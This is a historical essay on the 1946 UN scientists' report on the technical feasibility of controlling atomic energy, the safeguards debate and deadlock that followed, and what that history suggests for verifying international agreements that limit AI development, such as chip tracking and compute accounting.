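# The 1946 UN scientists' report on controlling atomic energy, and what it implies for verifying limits on AI

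## What the scientists found, August and September 1946

The United Nations General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 24 January 1946, less than six months after the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Commission's job was to propose ways of controlling atomic energy. Its twelve member countries included the United States, which had the world's only atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, the head of the American delegation, proposed an international atomic authority, with punishments for violators that no country could veto. This became known as the Baruch Plan.

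That summer Committee 2, the Commission's committee on control measures, wanted to know whether effective control of atomic energy was possible and by what methods. It put the question to the Scientific and Technical Committee, on which each of the twelve countries had one scientific adviser. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) does not list the committee's members. It names only the people attached to each national delegation between June and December. The British delegation included James Chadwick, who discovered the neutron, and the French delegation included the nuclear physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie. The American delegation included Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, and General Leslie Groves, who had commanded the Manhattan Project, the whole wartime effort to build the bomb.

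Historians generally name Hendrik Kramers, a Dutch theoretical physicist who had worked with Niels Bohr, as the chair and Richard Tolman of Caltech as the American member. Documents from the time are consistent with this but don't confirm it. The United Nations described Kramers as his country's alternate delegate in a June press release, *Hendrik Anthony Kramers, Alternate Delegate of the Netherlands* (1946). Department of State notes list Tolman with Baruch at a meeting with military representatives on 22 August. The Soviet delegation had two professors, S. P. Alexandrov and the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, and the Commission did not record which of them voted in September.

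The scientists did most of their work in informal discussions. The Commission's calendar lists nineteen of these before the committee voted on its report, the first on 25 July and fourteen in August. The Commission described the pace as almost daily, which is fair for the first and last weeks of August, but nobody met for ten days in the middle. The scientists had a draft by the end of August. They adopted it on 26 September, at only their second formal meeting, and the chairman's covering letter to Committee 2, the United Nations' *Report of the Chairman of the Scientific and Technical Committee* (1946), is dated the following day.

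The Commission gave no reason for the extra month. Its calendar lists three more informal discussions, on 3, 6 and 18 September, so the scientists had not set the draft aside, but three meetings in nearly four weeks doesn't suggest heavy rewriting. Only the Soviet member attached a reservation to his vote, and my guess is that the others were waiting while he got instructions from Moscow. Cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, watched their delegation closely that autumn, but those cables begin a month after the vote.

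### What the committee allowed itself to know

Everything the scientists used was already public. They had the prewar physics literature and what the US government had released since Hiroshima. The main releases were the physicist Henry Smyth's official history of the bomb project, the American report of March 1946 on international control, and two volumes of technical information from the American delegation. The scientists also had a press statement on the "denaturing" of nuclear fuel, which twelve Manhattan Project scientists had signed and which appears in the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Five of the twelve, including Oppenheimer, were also on the American delegation to the Commission, so some advisers the committee could consult knew much more about bombs than it could write down.

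The scientists admitted that the American releases left out the experimental detail that normally lets one physicist check another's work. They thought the material sound anyway, because it followed in an orderly way from pre-war nuclear physics and contradicted nothing in it. They also admitted that someone might have made a major discovery and kept it secret. They judged it improbable that any such discovery would invalidate their analysis, but they made the whole report conditional on there being none.

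The scientists deliberately left out politics. They saw at the start that a broad survey of control methods would draw them into political questions, which belonged to other committees. Committee 2 had asked both whether effective control was possible and by what methods, but because of this choice, they supplied only the facts about methods that a designer of controls would need.

Those facts start with nuclear fuel, the material that can sustain a chain reaction. One such fuel, uranium-235, occurs in nature, but it makes up only about one part in 140 of ordinary uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, a slightly heavier form of the same element. A country can get concentrated fuel by separating the two, but this is hard because they behave alike chemically and differ only a little in weight. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the Americans used two methods. They forced uranium gas through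 porous barriers again and again, because the lighter atoms got through slightly faster each time. They also bent beams of uranium molecules with magnets, which turned the lighter ones more sharply.

The alternative is to run a reactor on natural uranium. Spare neutrons from the chain reaction turn some of the uranium-238 into plutonium, which chemists can extract because it is a different element, though the radiation means they have to work by remote control. A reactor can also turn thorium into a third fuel, uranium-233, if some other fuel is included to keep the reaction going.

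A power reactor and a bomb can use the same fuel from the same plants. The scientists called the peaceful and destructive activities "almost inseparable". This is much of why control is difficult, since banning everything useful for bombs would have meant banning nearly all of atomic energy.

### From the mine to the bomb

The committee followed the uranium and asked how someone could cheat at each step. There were three ways. Diversion means secretly taking material from a declared plant. Seizure means a government openly taking over plants or stocks. Clandestine activities are mines, plants or weapons work unknown to the control agency. The scientists' general rule on diversion was that the later in the process material is stolen, the more immediate the danger, because a thief who starts with finished fuel needs fewer steps, fewer plants and less time to make a weapon.

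Mining looked like the easiest stage to control. Ore is bulky, mining is a familiar industry, and large quantities of rock, concentrate and waste have to be moved, so keeping track of any significant amount seemed feasible. Turning stolen ore into a bomb would also take a long time and a lot of industrial work. The scientists still gave mining special weight because every later stage depends on uranium. They called the outlook for controlling it hopeful in their summary, but were slightly less optimistic in their first chapter. There they said that perhaps the principal difficulty for control was that uranium is also a by-product of other ores, mainly vanadium, and is present in old mine tailings and slag. Inspectors can find a uranium mine, but they would have more trouble detecting a vanadium mill that secretly keeps its uranium.

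Chemical plants next turn the concentrated ore into purified uranium compounds and then into metal. Every plant loses some of the material it processes, so a manager could steal a little and record it as ordinary loss. Theft is even harder to detect in the metal shops, where the quantities are smaller. The scientists thought that only very close and careful safeguards would be adequate at these stages.

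The next stage is the production of nuclear fuel, in separation plants and in reactors with their extraction works. The committee called this the crucial stage because its output can go almost directly into a bomb. That output is tiny compared with the mass of material that goes in, and the scientists suspected that even the people running such a plant might struggle to say exactly how much fuel was where. If so, an inspector could not catch a manager who was diverting fuel just by reading the plant's records.

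Making a bomb out of finished fuel takes very skilled people and special equipment but no large establishment, and the committee thought a secret workshop using diverted fuel would be "extremely difficult to discover". So the safeguards have to prevent anyone from diverting the fuel in the first place.

A government that wanted to avoid the declared plants altogether would have to build its own, which the scientists thought would be much harder to hide. Secret mines would require moving a lot of rock, and secret fuel plants would require a large industrial effort with many unusual side activities. The scientists added that someone might split such a plant into smaller units that would be harder to find, a qualification that has held up very well. The most serious seizure would be of a stock of concentrated fuel, followed by the plants that make it. A seized mine would be of little use to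 anyone without a fuel plant.

Some power reactors make new fuel while they burn the old, and the committee wanted those under the same strict safeguards as the big plutonium reactors. Others only consume fuel, but an owner could rebuild one for another purpose. Small research reactors caused little concern unless there were many of them.

### Seventy bombs a year, or thirty-five hundred

How much uranium would a cheat need? The scientists worked an example from public figures. World production in 1939 was roughly 1,000 tons of uranium a year. At one part in 140, that contains about 7,000 kilograms of uranium-235. For the amount in one bomb they had only a forecast from 1941, which put the critical size (the smallest lump that will explode) somewhere between 2 and 100 kilograms. Divide, and the annual supply makes

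- 7,000 ÷ 100 = 70 bombs, or
- 7,000 ÷ 2 = 3,500 bombs.

The same 7,000 kilograms would supply about two million kilowatts for a year in power stations that turn a tenth of the heat into electricity.

The bomb figures assume that the separation plants recover every gram, and they leave out new mines and any plutonium. The factor of fifty between the two answers comes entirely from the assumed size of the bomb, which matters a lot for control. An inspector who can reliably notice 100 kilograms missing would catch the theft of enough material for one large bomb, but could miss the theft of enough for almost fifty small ones. The amount a bomb actually needed was secret. The Hiroshima bomb held about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, of which roughly 50 were uranium-235. At that rate, the world's ore would have been enough for about 140 bombs a year. Later designs needed much less.

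The committee's other set of numbers came from American publications on what the wartime project had cost. Congress had appropriated $1.95 billion by the end of June 1945. The main construction costs were these:

| Installation | What it was for | Cost, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion plant | Separating uranium-235 | 545 |
| Electromagnetic plant | Separating uranium-235 | 350 |
| Thermal diffusion plant | Separating uranium-235 | 10.5 |
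| Clinton reactor | Experimental reactor | 12 |
| Hanford | Making plutonium | 350 |
| Los Alamos | Designing and building the bomb | 60 |

Nearly all of the $1.95 billion went into getting the fuel. Los Alamos accounts for about 3 percent. That slightly understates its share, because the total covers running costs and research as well as buildings, but compared with the other construction in the table, Los Alamos is still only 4.5 percent.

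Inspectors could detect fuel plants more easily than bomb workshops. Hanford covered 600 square miles and had 45,000 construction workers at its peak, and the diffusion plant was a four-storey building half a mile long. Such plants would be hard to hide, at least while fuel production still required facilities like those of 1945. The bomb workshop was smaller and cheaper, and a second country would not have to repeat all the research that went into the first bomb.

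### The answer, and what it left out

The scientists answered Committee 2 in one sentence near the end of the report. They did "not find any basis in the available scientific facts" for thinking effective control "not technologically feasible".

The scientists reported that they had found no technical obstacle that rules out control. This is a weaker claim than saying that some scheme of control would work, and they had no scheme to test.

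The committee's failure to find an obstacle is still some evidence that control was technically feasible, because it had looked at every stage from the mine to the weapon. If anyone could have made nuclear fuel from common rock in a garage, the committee would have reached a different conclusion. It had good grounds for saying that uranium was the necessary starting point and that the fuel plants were enormous, and both facts made control easier.

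The September report was based on about a month of work, using only public information, and it never defined "effective" control. It didn't specify how many kilograms of nuclear material could go missing before control had failed, or how much warning other countries should have before a cheat got a bomb. Someone who thought a month's warning was plenty and someone who wanted two years could both sign the report, then disagree about what a treaty should require. The scientists could hardly have set a threshold for missing material anyway, because the amount needed for a bomb was uncertain by a factor of fifty.

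The scientists also wrote that without appropriate safeguards at each stage, it would be difficult to make sure that no diversion took place. They did not discuss or imply anything about whether control was politically feasible, and they recommended no particular system.

Despite that last disclaimer, parts of the report look a lot like design advice: spreading stocks and plants over a wide area, keeping stocks as low as operations allow, and having the people in charge of safeguards take part in new research so that they can keep up with it. A suspicious reader in Moscow might have noticed that the last of these fits the American proposals, in which an international authority would itself carry out all the dangerous work.

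### The Soviet vote

The committee adopted the report unanimously, with one reservation. The Soviet member voted yes on the understanding that most of the conclusions were "hypothetical and conditional", because the committee's information was limited and incomplete, as the report acknowledged.

Scientifically, this is hard to fault, and a physicist from any country might have wanted it on the record. The scientists had written much the same thing in their introduction. Almost everything they knew about the fuel plants came from one government, which had published no full account of its experiments, and their report often describes processes as "said to be" or "reported to have been" in use.

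A purely scientific reservation, though, would normally identify which conclusions were shaky, and the Soviet member's phrase covers "the majority" of them without naming one. The estimate of bombs per year was plainly shaky, as were the passages on uranium-233 and denatured fuel. But other conclusions, such as that ore is heavy and that chemical plants lose material, did not depend on what the Americans chose to publish.

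The phrase also suited the Soviet government, which had argued in July that countries should outlaw the bomb first and discuss a control agency only afterwards. A flat statement from Soviet and American scientists that control was feasible would have helped the American case for the reverse order. But a vote against the report would have made the Soviet Union look opposed to verification itself. The Soviet scientist Skobeltsyn was worried about this impression. According to the Wilson Center, he wrote to Molotov and to Lavrentii Beria, who oversaw the Soviet bomb project, on 12 October, sixteen days after the vote, that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and that its position was weak because it appeared to oppose the whole idea of verification and control. Giving a qualified yes allowed the Soviet Union to stay in the consensus while committing itself to very little.

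The caution was probably both real and useful to somebody, and any honest reader of the report could share it. Skobeltsyn's letter is a reason not to treat the Soviet scientists as saboteurs, since he was pressing his own government to take a more active part.

### How the assumptions held up

The committee's most basic claim was that uranium and thorium are the only raw materials for nuclear fuel. It called the prospect of finding others highly speculative, and eighty years later no one has built a nuclear weapon without uranium or thorium. Even a hydrogen bomb, which draws much of its energy from light elements, needs a fission bomb to set it off.

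Denatured fuel has a more mixed record. Denaturing mixes in another isotope that spoils the fuel for bombs but leaves it usable in a reactor, and that ordinary chemistry cannot remove. The twelve scientists in the Department of State release had already warned against relying on it. They wrote that in some cases denaturing would only make a weapon less effective, and that a country could reverse it with a smaller version of the Oak Ridge plants. They estimated that this would take one to three years if the plants had to be built, and months if they already existed. The 1946 committee therefore mentioned denaturing only "to the extent" that it proved feasible and effective.

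The idea of spoiling nuclear material so that it couldn't be used in bombs more or less worked for uranium but largely failed for plutonium. Most power reactors today run on uranium with a few percent of uranium-235, which nobody can make explode without enriching it further. But in 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb made from what it later called reactor-grade plutonium, the kind that was supposed to be spoiled.

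Cheaper isotope separation weakened the report's conclusions more than any other later development. The scientists had said that someone might find a simpler and cheaper method than the American ones, which would make bombs easier to produce. That method turned out to be the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that throws the heavier uranium outwards. American engineers had tried it during the war and given it up. In the 1950s Soviet engineers, working with captured German and Austrian specialists, got it to run reliably.

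A centrifuge plant uses a small fraction of the electricity of a diffusion plant, and its thousands of small, identical machines can fit in an ordinary industrial hall or under a mountain. Pakistan used centrifuges to enrich the uranium for its first bombs, working from designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken out of the Netherlands in the 1970s. Iran was building its plant at Natanz in secret until an exile group exposed it in 2002. A good part of the committee's confidence about clandestine plants had rested on 1945 technology, which required a half-mile building that nobody could hide. The centrifuge also makes denaturing a weaker safeguard, because low-enriched reactor fuel has already been through most of the separation work that bomb material needs.

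Governments were also doing work they had not disclosed. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, a year before the committee met. Soviet physicists were using the same physics, and in part the American design, which spies had brought them, so this was hardly the hidden discovery that the scientists had hedged against. They started their first reactor in December 1946 and exploded their first bomb in August 1949, when the CIA's best guess was still the middle of 1953. But American analysts were watching from outside, with no right to enter a mine or a plant. The committee had argued that the main protection against hidden work would be good safeguards on the known, peaceful industry. The Soviet Union had no such safeguards in 1949, so its bomb did not test that argument.

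## From the finding to the deadlock, October 1946 to 1952

Committee 2 took up the scientists' report on 2 October 1946. On 8 October its members unanimously accepted a Canadian motion to work out which safeguards each stage of production would need. The report had described how a government could cheat, and the diplomats now had to work with scientists to determine what would stop it. They met informally about twice a week from 15 October and had a draft of the safeguards report by 13 December.

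The Canadian, British and American delegations supplied the outside experts. Those three countries had built the wartime bomb together, so the governments that owned the plants were again describing them to Soviet delegates who could not visit them.

### What inspectors could count

Committee 2 defined five kinds of safeguard, which differ mainly in how far an outsider gets into the running of a plant. Accounting means measuring and reporting what goes in and out. Inspection adds independent scrutiny of the work. Under supervision, the outsiders are there from day to day and can give the managers certain orders, such as to stop work for a stocktaking. Under management, the international agency appoints the person who runs the plant. Licensing is permission to operate on conditions, which can include any of the milder measures. The UN Atomic Energy Commission published the committee's conclusions,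 which come to this:

| Stage | Control that Committee 2 thought adequate |
|---|---|
| Mines and mills | Inspection, with guards |
| Refineries, chemical and metal plants | Inspection, with the right to stop the plant and take stock |
| Isotope separation plants | Management by the agency |
| Large reactors | Supervised design and construction, then anything up to management by the agency |
| Plutonium extraction plants | Management by the agency |
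| Small research reactors | A licence and periodic inspection |

Mines still looked easy to control. Governments already inspected mines for precious minerals, where much smaller thefts mattered, without seriously hampering the owners. Refineries were harder to control, but still manageable. The best of them could account for their material to within about 1 per cent over a year, but the error over a single month might be several times larger, so the committee wanted inspectors to be able to halt a refinery and clean it out. Inspectors could also compare a refinery's accounts for uranium and radium, which should agree because the ore contains both.

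All of this relies on the material balance. The material that went into the plant should equal what came out plus what is still inside. If it doesn't, someone has either measured badly or stolen material, and it's impossible to tell which from the books alone.

Committee 2 decided that nobody could rely on this method at an isotope separation plant. Such plants held a great deal of uranium at every degree of enrichment, and the available instruments could not strictly account for the uranium-235 between one end of the plant and the other. The plants also had no dangerous radiation to deter thieves.

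The committee gave its 1 per cent figure only for refineries and offered none for separation plants, but a rough calculation, which it did not make, shows the possible scale of the error. If separation plants processed the 7,000 kilograms of uranium-235 in a year's ore and kept accounts as accurate as those of the best refineries, an error of 1 per cent would be 70 kilograms, more than the Hiroshima bomb contained. The 1 per cent was a "probable error", meaning that the true error exceeds it half the time. If the errors follow a bell curve, the accounts would be off by more than 200 kilograms about one year in twenty, even if no one had diverted any uranium.

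Plutonium had its own difficulties. Uranium slugs come out of a reactor so radioactive that stealing them would probably kill the thief, but this protection disappears as chemists purify the plutonium, which could then be in a weapon within days. No one could accurately determine how much plutonium the slugs contained, and some always went missing in the chemistry, so a manager could pass off theft as normal loss. He could also make plutonium that never appeared in the books by hiding extra uranium in or around the reactor.

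So the committee concluded that the agency had to run these plants itself. It gave the poor material balance as one important reason, but said the agency would have to do so even with much better measurements, because the work was inherently dangerous. The demand for management was therefore partly a judgement about how much risk other countries should have to bear. A committee more willing to accept risk might have settled for resident inspectors with the power to stop the plant.

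### From measurement to sovereignty

In practice, this meant foreigners would choose and control the managers of the most sensitive factories in the Soviet Union. They would also have to look for undeclared factories, so the committee wanted the agency to be able to travel freely, get access to suspicious sites, and carry out surveys from the ground and the air. Governments would report regularly on their geology, their large mines and their stocks of specialised equipment. Inspectors would watch for plants that used unusual amounts of electricity or river water.

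The committee admitted that any search good enough to find hidden plants would also reveal things unconnected with atomic energy. It suggested restraints, such as requiring demonstrable grounds for suspicion before an inspection, but left the conflict with national sovereignty for later. Alexandrov, the Soviet professor, refused to discuss aerial surveys, saying they had more to do with economic and other matters than with finding secret uranium mines. His complaint about what the surveys would reveal was fair, and the committee had partly conceded it. But he offered no other way to find a mine in an empty part of Siberia, and the committee considered aerial surveys essential in such places.

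Some of the confidence behind the search plan was misplaced. The committee saw no technological reason to expect that fuel plants would be small enough to escape notice in the next few years, yet it had put gas centrifuges on its own list of equipment for governments to report.

Like the scientists, the committee had little hope of finding a secret bomb workshop. It also thought no technical measure was likely to stop a government set on aggression from seizing the plants on its territory. It left for future discussion the idea of arranging for someone to damage or destroy the plants before a government could take them.

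### How "no basis" became "feasible"

In September the scientists had said only that they found no basis for thinking control was technologically unfeasible, but by the end of December the Commission was asserting that it was feasible "scientifically, technologically, and practically".

The Commission claimed much more than the scientists had. It dropped the limit to "available scientific facts" and added the word "practically". It also extended the claim to eliminating atomic weapons from national armaments, although the scientists had not studied how anyone would confirm that a country had given up the bombs it already had.

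The stronger wording came through the American delegation. On 5 December it gave the Commission findings and recommendations to put in its report. On 20 December the Commission accepted the principles behind them and told its Working Committee, on which all twelve countries sat, to include the findings and recommendations and adjust their language to match a disarmament resolution that the General Assembly had passed unanimously on 14 December. The Commission did not mark which phrases came from this editing, but "practically" was most likely in the American text. The scientists' committee did not meet in December.

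The safeguards report gave the new claim some support, since it showed in detail how inspection could work at a mine or a refinery. But Committee 2 had said that its findings were not a plan. It had assumed that the agency's staff would be competent and loyal, and had not discussed what kind of agency would employ them. It's hard to see how anyone could have known that such a system was practical. The December sentence comes from a text that governments adopted, and that two of them declined to support, so it isn't the scientists' verdict.

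### The votes of December

The Commission discussed the American proposals on 17 December and approved them in principle on the 20th. The same day, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, explained why his delegation would not help draft the report. On 27 December the Soviet member of the Working Committee took no part in the discussion for the same reason. The Polish delegate joined the discussion but thought it useless to forward any report until the great powers agreed on the principles.

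The others could not agree on the veto either. The question was whether a permanent member of the Security Council could obstruct the agency's daily work, for example by blocking an inspection, and whether it could block punishment after a violation. The Working Committee sent up the disputed paragraphs without agreement, singling out the words "by veto or otherwise" in the passage on punishment. Since the Soviet member was not participating, the Americans had evidently failed to persuade some of their own side.

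The Commission kept the disputed language on 30 December. The main visible change from the draft was a pair of quotation marks around "veto". Truman (1947), in *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch as U.S. Representative*, gave the final vote as ten to nothing with two abstentions, and Time named the abstainers as Russia and Poland. Truman congratulated Baruch on getting the American proposal accepted. The Commission, which decided by majority, had accepted it, but the report now went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

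According to a history from the US Department of Energy's technical information office (OSTI), the Soviet Union abstained because the plan did not prohibit the bomb. The recommended treaty would in fact have banned making, possessing or using atomic weapons, but the Soviet government wanted a separate ban first. Under the Commission's plan, the ban was part of a larger treaty that would take effect in stages, and the Commission would decide when to move from one stage to the next. The Soviet Union could expect to lose those votes. It might have opened its mines and plants to inspection and then waited for a majority friendly to the United States to tell the Americans to give up their bombs.

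### Two plans and no agreement

The Security Council sent the problem back to the Commission in March 1947. On 11 June the Soviet Union proposed its own control system, in which governments would keep their mines and plants. An international commission would inspect declared facilities periodically, investigate suspected violations and make recommendations to governments and the Security Council. This was a real move towards inspection. Countries including Canada and Australia sent written questions about how it would work. On 15 August Committee 2 decided that the proposals were not an adequate basis for its work.

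The majority had moved the other way, and its second report, of 11 September 1947, proposed an agency that would own dangerous plants as well as run them, according to the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Index to the Three Reports of the Commission* (1949). The first report had left open who would own the plants and said that the agency need not own mines. Inspectors would need a warrant or special consent to enter some private or restricted places, but military reservations would not be exempt from inspection.

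Andrei Vyshinsky, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, later complained at the United Nations that the majority had praised inspection until the Soviet Union offered it, then decided it was no good without ownership. His complaint doesn't fit the dates very well, because Committee 2 had concluded that inspection was not enough for fuel plants six months before the Soviet offer. He had a better case when he called the proposed agency an international trust that the United States would dominate through its reliable majority, because that majority had just approved the American proposals by ten votes to none.

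In its third report, of 17 May 1948, the Commission declared an impasse and recommended suspending its work. The Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving the three reports. In November the General Assembly asked the six powers that had sponsored the Commission to consult each other, and China requested the meeting on 22 July 1949 (United Nations, 1949). Five weeks later the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. The six powers continued talking until January 1950, when the Soviet delegate walked out over who should represent China. In January 1952 the General Assembly dissolved the Commission and gave its work to a new Disarmament Commission.

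The delay also made the technical problem worse. In 1946 the Americans had only a handful of bombs, and inspectors would have had only a short history to check. Every year of unmonitored production added fuel that no one could later account for precisely, so a government could hide a stock within the errors in its old records. The Soviet government acknowledged this problem in its disarmament proposals of May 1955.

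### Why the negotiations failed

Perhaps no agreement was ever possible, because Stalin was determined to build a bomb. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), found little reason to think that a different American approach would have changed Stalin's mind. Soviet physicists started their first reactor on 25 December 1946, five days before the Commission's vote. This is strong evidence that Stalin would not have stopped his programme on the basis of promises, but weaker evidence about what he would have done if the Americans had offered to disarm early, because they never did.

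The Americans meant to keep their bombs until controls were working. According to OSTI, they considered no concessions on the staged plan as a whole. They were rapidly demobilising their army, saw Soviet troops as a threat to Europe and regarded the bomb as making up for their smaller army. An earlier American military paper, published by the State Department, urged the government to lead on international control while the United States was still the only country with the bomb, since its advantage would fade. That advice is consistent with sincerely wanting control and also wanting to settle the terms from a position of strength.

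The veto got most of the public attention. In October 1946, Henry Wallace, whom Truman had just dismissed as secretary of commerce, blamed the impasse on Baruch's "stern and inflexible" stance, according to the notes to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*. But the veto on punishment probably mattered less than the argument about it suggests. The Commission noted in its recommendations that a grave violation might entitle other countries to act in self-defence, and no Security Council vote could take that right away. No voting clause could force a great power to accept punishment, either. On the agency's daily work, the Soviet foreign minister, Molotov, had said early in December that the veto would not apply inside the control commissions. The two sides still could not agree in 1947, when they argued mostly about ownership and inspection.

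Soviet fear of inspection explains more of the deadlock. Alexandrov refused to discuss surveys in a technical committee, before there was a treaty to sign. The Soviet Union treated ordinary maps and economic statistics as secrets, and foreign surveyors would have shown its rivals what it had and how weak it still was after the war. Its 1947 plan accepted visits to declared plants, which would have revealed far less than the majority's surveys and resident managers. When President Eisenhower proposed mutual aerial photography in 1955, Khrushchev also rejected that as spying.

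Barton Bernstein, in *The Quest for Security* (1974), argued that neither government would take the risks that the other required. This seems about right and fits the evidence better than blaming one side's bad faith. The Americans would not disarm until Stalin had opened his country, which he would not do while they had bombs and he had none.

Politics mostly settled questions the scientists had left open, rather than overriding them. The scientists had not said how much missing fuel was too much, who should run the plants, or whether disarmament or inspection should come first, and the governments split on these points. The technical work didn't bring the two sides closer, either. As Committee 2 looked more carefully at fuel plants, it asked for more intrusive controls, which were harder for the Soviet Union to accept.

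### What later inspections showed

The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, is in some ways closer to the Soviet proposal of 1947 than to the American one. Countries own and run their plants, report what they have, and let inspectors check those reports. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, most countries without nuclear weapons accept such checks on all their nuclear material. The agency also set the thresholds that the 1946 scientists could not. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly what a country would need for a first bomb.

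Material balances never became perfect. In 1994 it emerged that a Japanese fuel plant at Tokai could not properly account for about 70 kilograms of plutonium, more than eight times the agency's threshold. The plutonium had built up as dust and residue inside the equipment, and none had been stolen. To recover most of it, the operators had to stop the plant and clean it out, the remedy Committee 2 had prescribed for refineries. Committee 2 was right about the measurement problem, but it wrongly expected countries to insist on its solution. Governments have accepted errors like this for decades without handing their plants to an international manager.

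Iraq exposed a more serious weakness. In the 1980s inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found it in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly building plants to enrich uranium with magnets, as the Americans had done at Oak Ridge. Western intelligence agencies had seen the largest site, Tarmiya, without understanding what it was for. Committee 2 had also warned that aerial photographs could show that a plant existed, but that someone would have to go inside to learn what it did. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq's defeat in 1991, with help from a defector and access rights imposed by the Security Council.

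The inspectors had failed to find clandestine plants largely because governments had assigned them to check declared ones. After Iraq, the agency drew up a voluntary additional protocol, which it approved in 1997. The protocol gives inspectors more information and wider access, and lets them take environmental samples that can reveal undeclared work. Many of these powers resemble those Committee 2 had asked for in 1946. The Iraqi case therefore counts against reading the scientists' September 1946 finding to mean that checking the books of known plants is enough, but it doesn't refute the finding itself.

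North Korea is a harder case because the inspectors' samples did show, in 1992, that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. It refused the inspectors access to two suspected waste sites, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

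## The 1946 finding as a precedent for verifying limits on AI, 2021 to 2026

People often look to nuclear history for advice on governing AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that do so. Some examine current international inspection, and others examine the 1940s, when governments were still deciding whether to have inspectors.

For those early years, Hatz relies heavily on *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the Baruch Plan and its rivals. Its encouraging lesson is that proposals that would normally look naive can become official policy if a new technology is frightening enough and world politics is already in upheaval. Influential Americans seriously considered giving up their country's monopoly on the bomb. But Zaidi and Dafoe also think that by mid-1946 the American and Soviet governments were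 negotiating largely for propaganda. They call the failure of the talks "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes.

Other writers draw different lessons from the same failure. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose 2025 study Hatz summarises, think the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance, and they expect rivals to react the same way to any AI agreement that freezes one country's lead. The campaign group ControlAI, in *Cold War to Code War*, concludes that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when humanity would benefit. A blog post, *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. Emery-Xu and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, by contrast revive the idea of international control because they think new technologies may need something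 that ambitious.

One failed negotiation can't support all of this. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that the episode is a single observation, and that one large shock might have changed how it ended. They reply that historians can study many separate moments within the episode to see how officials formed beliefs, reacted to news and chose strategies, and should not treat the outcome as the main evidence.

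The reply is only partly convincing, because the moments are not independent. Mostly the same few men in the same two governments made the decisions. But the objection hardly affects the technical findings of 1946. How accurately operators can account for enriched uranium at a plant doesn't depend on who led the Soviet Union, and inspectors have since tested such accounting in many countries.

Most of these arguments concern the Baruch Plan or the negotiation as a whole. Hatz's account of the early proposals covers Niels Bohr's wartime appeals to Churchill and Roosevelt for international control, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report (the American report of March 1946, on which Baruch built his proposal) and the Baruch Plan itself. Zaidi and Dafoe's table of key dates has no entry between Baruch's speech in June 1946 and the vote in December. The scientists' September report appears in neither, although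 it bears most directly on verification. The closer comparison below, which applies Committee 2's question to AI, does not come from these writers.

### Committee 2's question, asked about AI

The UN General Assembly set up an independent scientific panel on AI in 2025, but the panel may not be the right body to ask whether there is a scientific reason to think that governments could not effectively control AI. Its mandate is to survey research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects outside the military field, which is much broader than the question Committee 2 asked its scientists.

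Scher and Thiergart (2024) come closer to an answer in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that favours an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, but they were not speaking for the institute. They considered an agreement between the United States and China, and assumed that leaders on both sides seriously wanted a deal and that any cheating party would have a state's resources.

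They chose three things that inspectors might have to check. The first is where the AI chips are. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that nobody moves them. They could start immediately. Alternatively, a chip could report its own location by answering signals from servers around the world. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies to a server within 5 milliseconds must be within about 750 kilometres of it. The chip would prove its identity with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could fake the location.

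The second is whether anyone is using known chips for a large training run, the long computation that produces a new model. A data centre could keep a log of what its chips did. Inspectors would repeat some of the logged work in a facility both sides trusted, then add up the unexplained chip-hours and check whether they were enough for a forbidden run.

This is a material balance for compute, and it has the same weakness as the one for uranium. Scher and Thiergart don't put a number on the error, but a rough calculation shows how much it could matter. A site with 100,000 chips provides 876 million chip-hours a year. If inspectors can explain all but 1 per cent, about 8.8 million are left over. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of 2023, performs roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations in an hour of training, so the leftover hours would be enough for

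- 8.8 million × 1.4 × 10¹⁸ = about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The largest training runs of 2026 are many times bigger. A cheat could not hide a run that size within a 1 per cent error, but could hide a smaller one that still exceeds the EU threshold.

Inspectors might also make cheating physically harder. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas chips that answer users' questions mostly send out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The operator could keep serving customers but could not efficiently train a large model. This needs only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors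 would need access to the building but not to anyone's code. It would be much less intrusive than the resident managers that Committee 2 wanted in Soviet plants.

A more ambitious device is a tamper-proof processor that sits beside each chip, records the chip's activity and controls which other chips it can exchange data with. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips.

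The third check is whether a model evaluation is genuine. A country might submit a weak model for testing and run a stronger one. A sealed area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved could confirm that the two models match, without revealing their contents. But existing chips may not be secure enough to resist a government's attacks, and the tests are immature.

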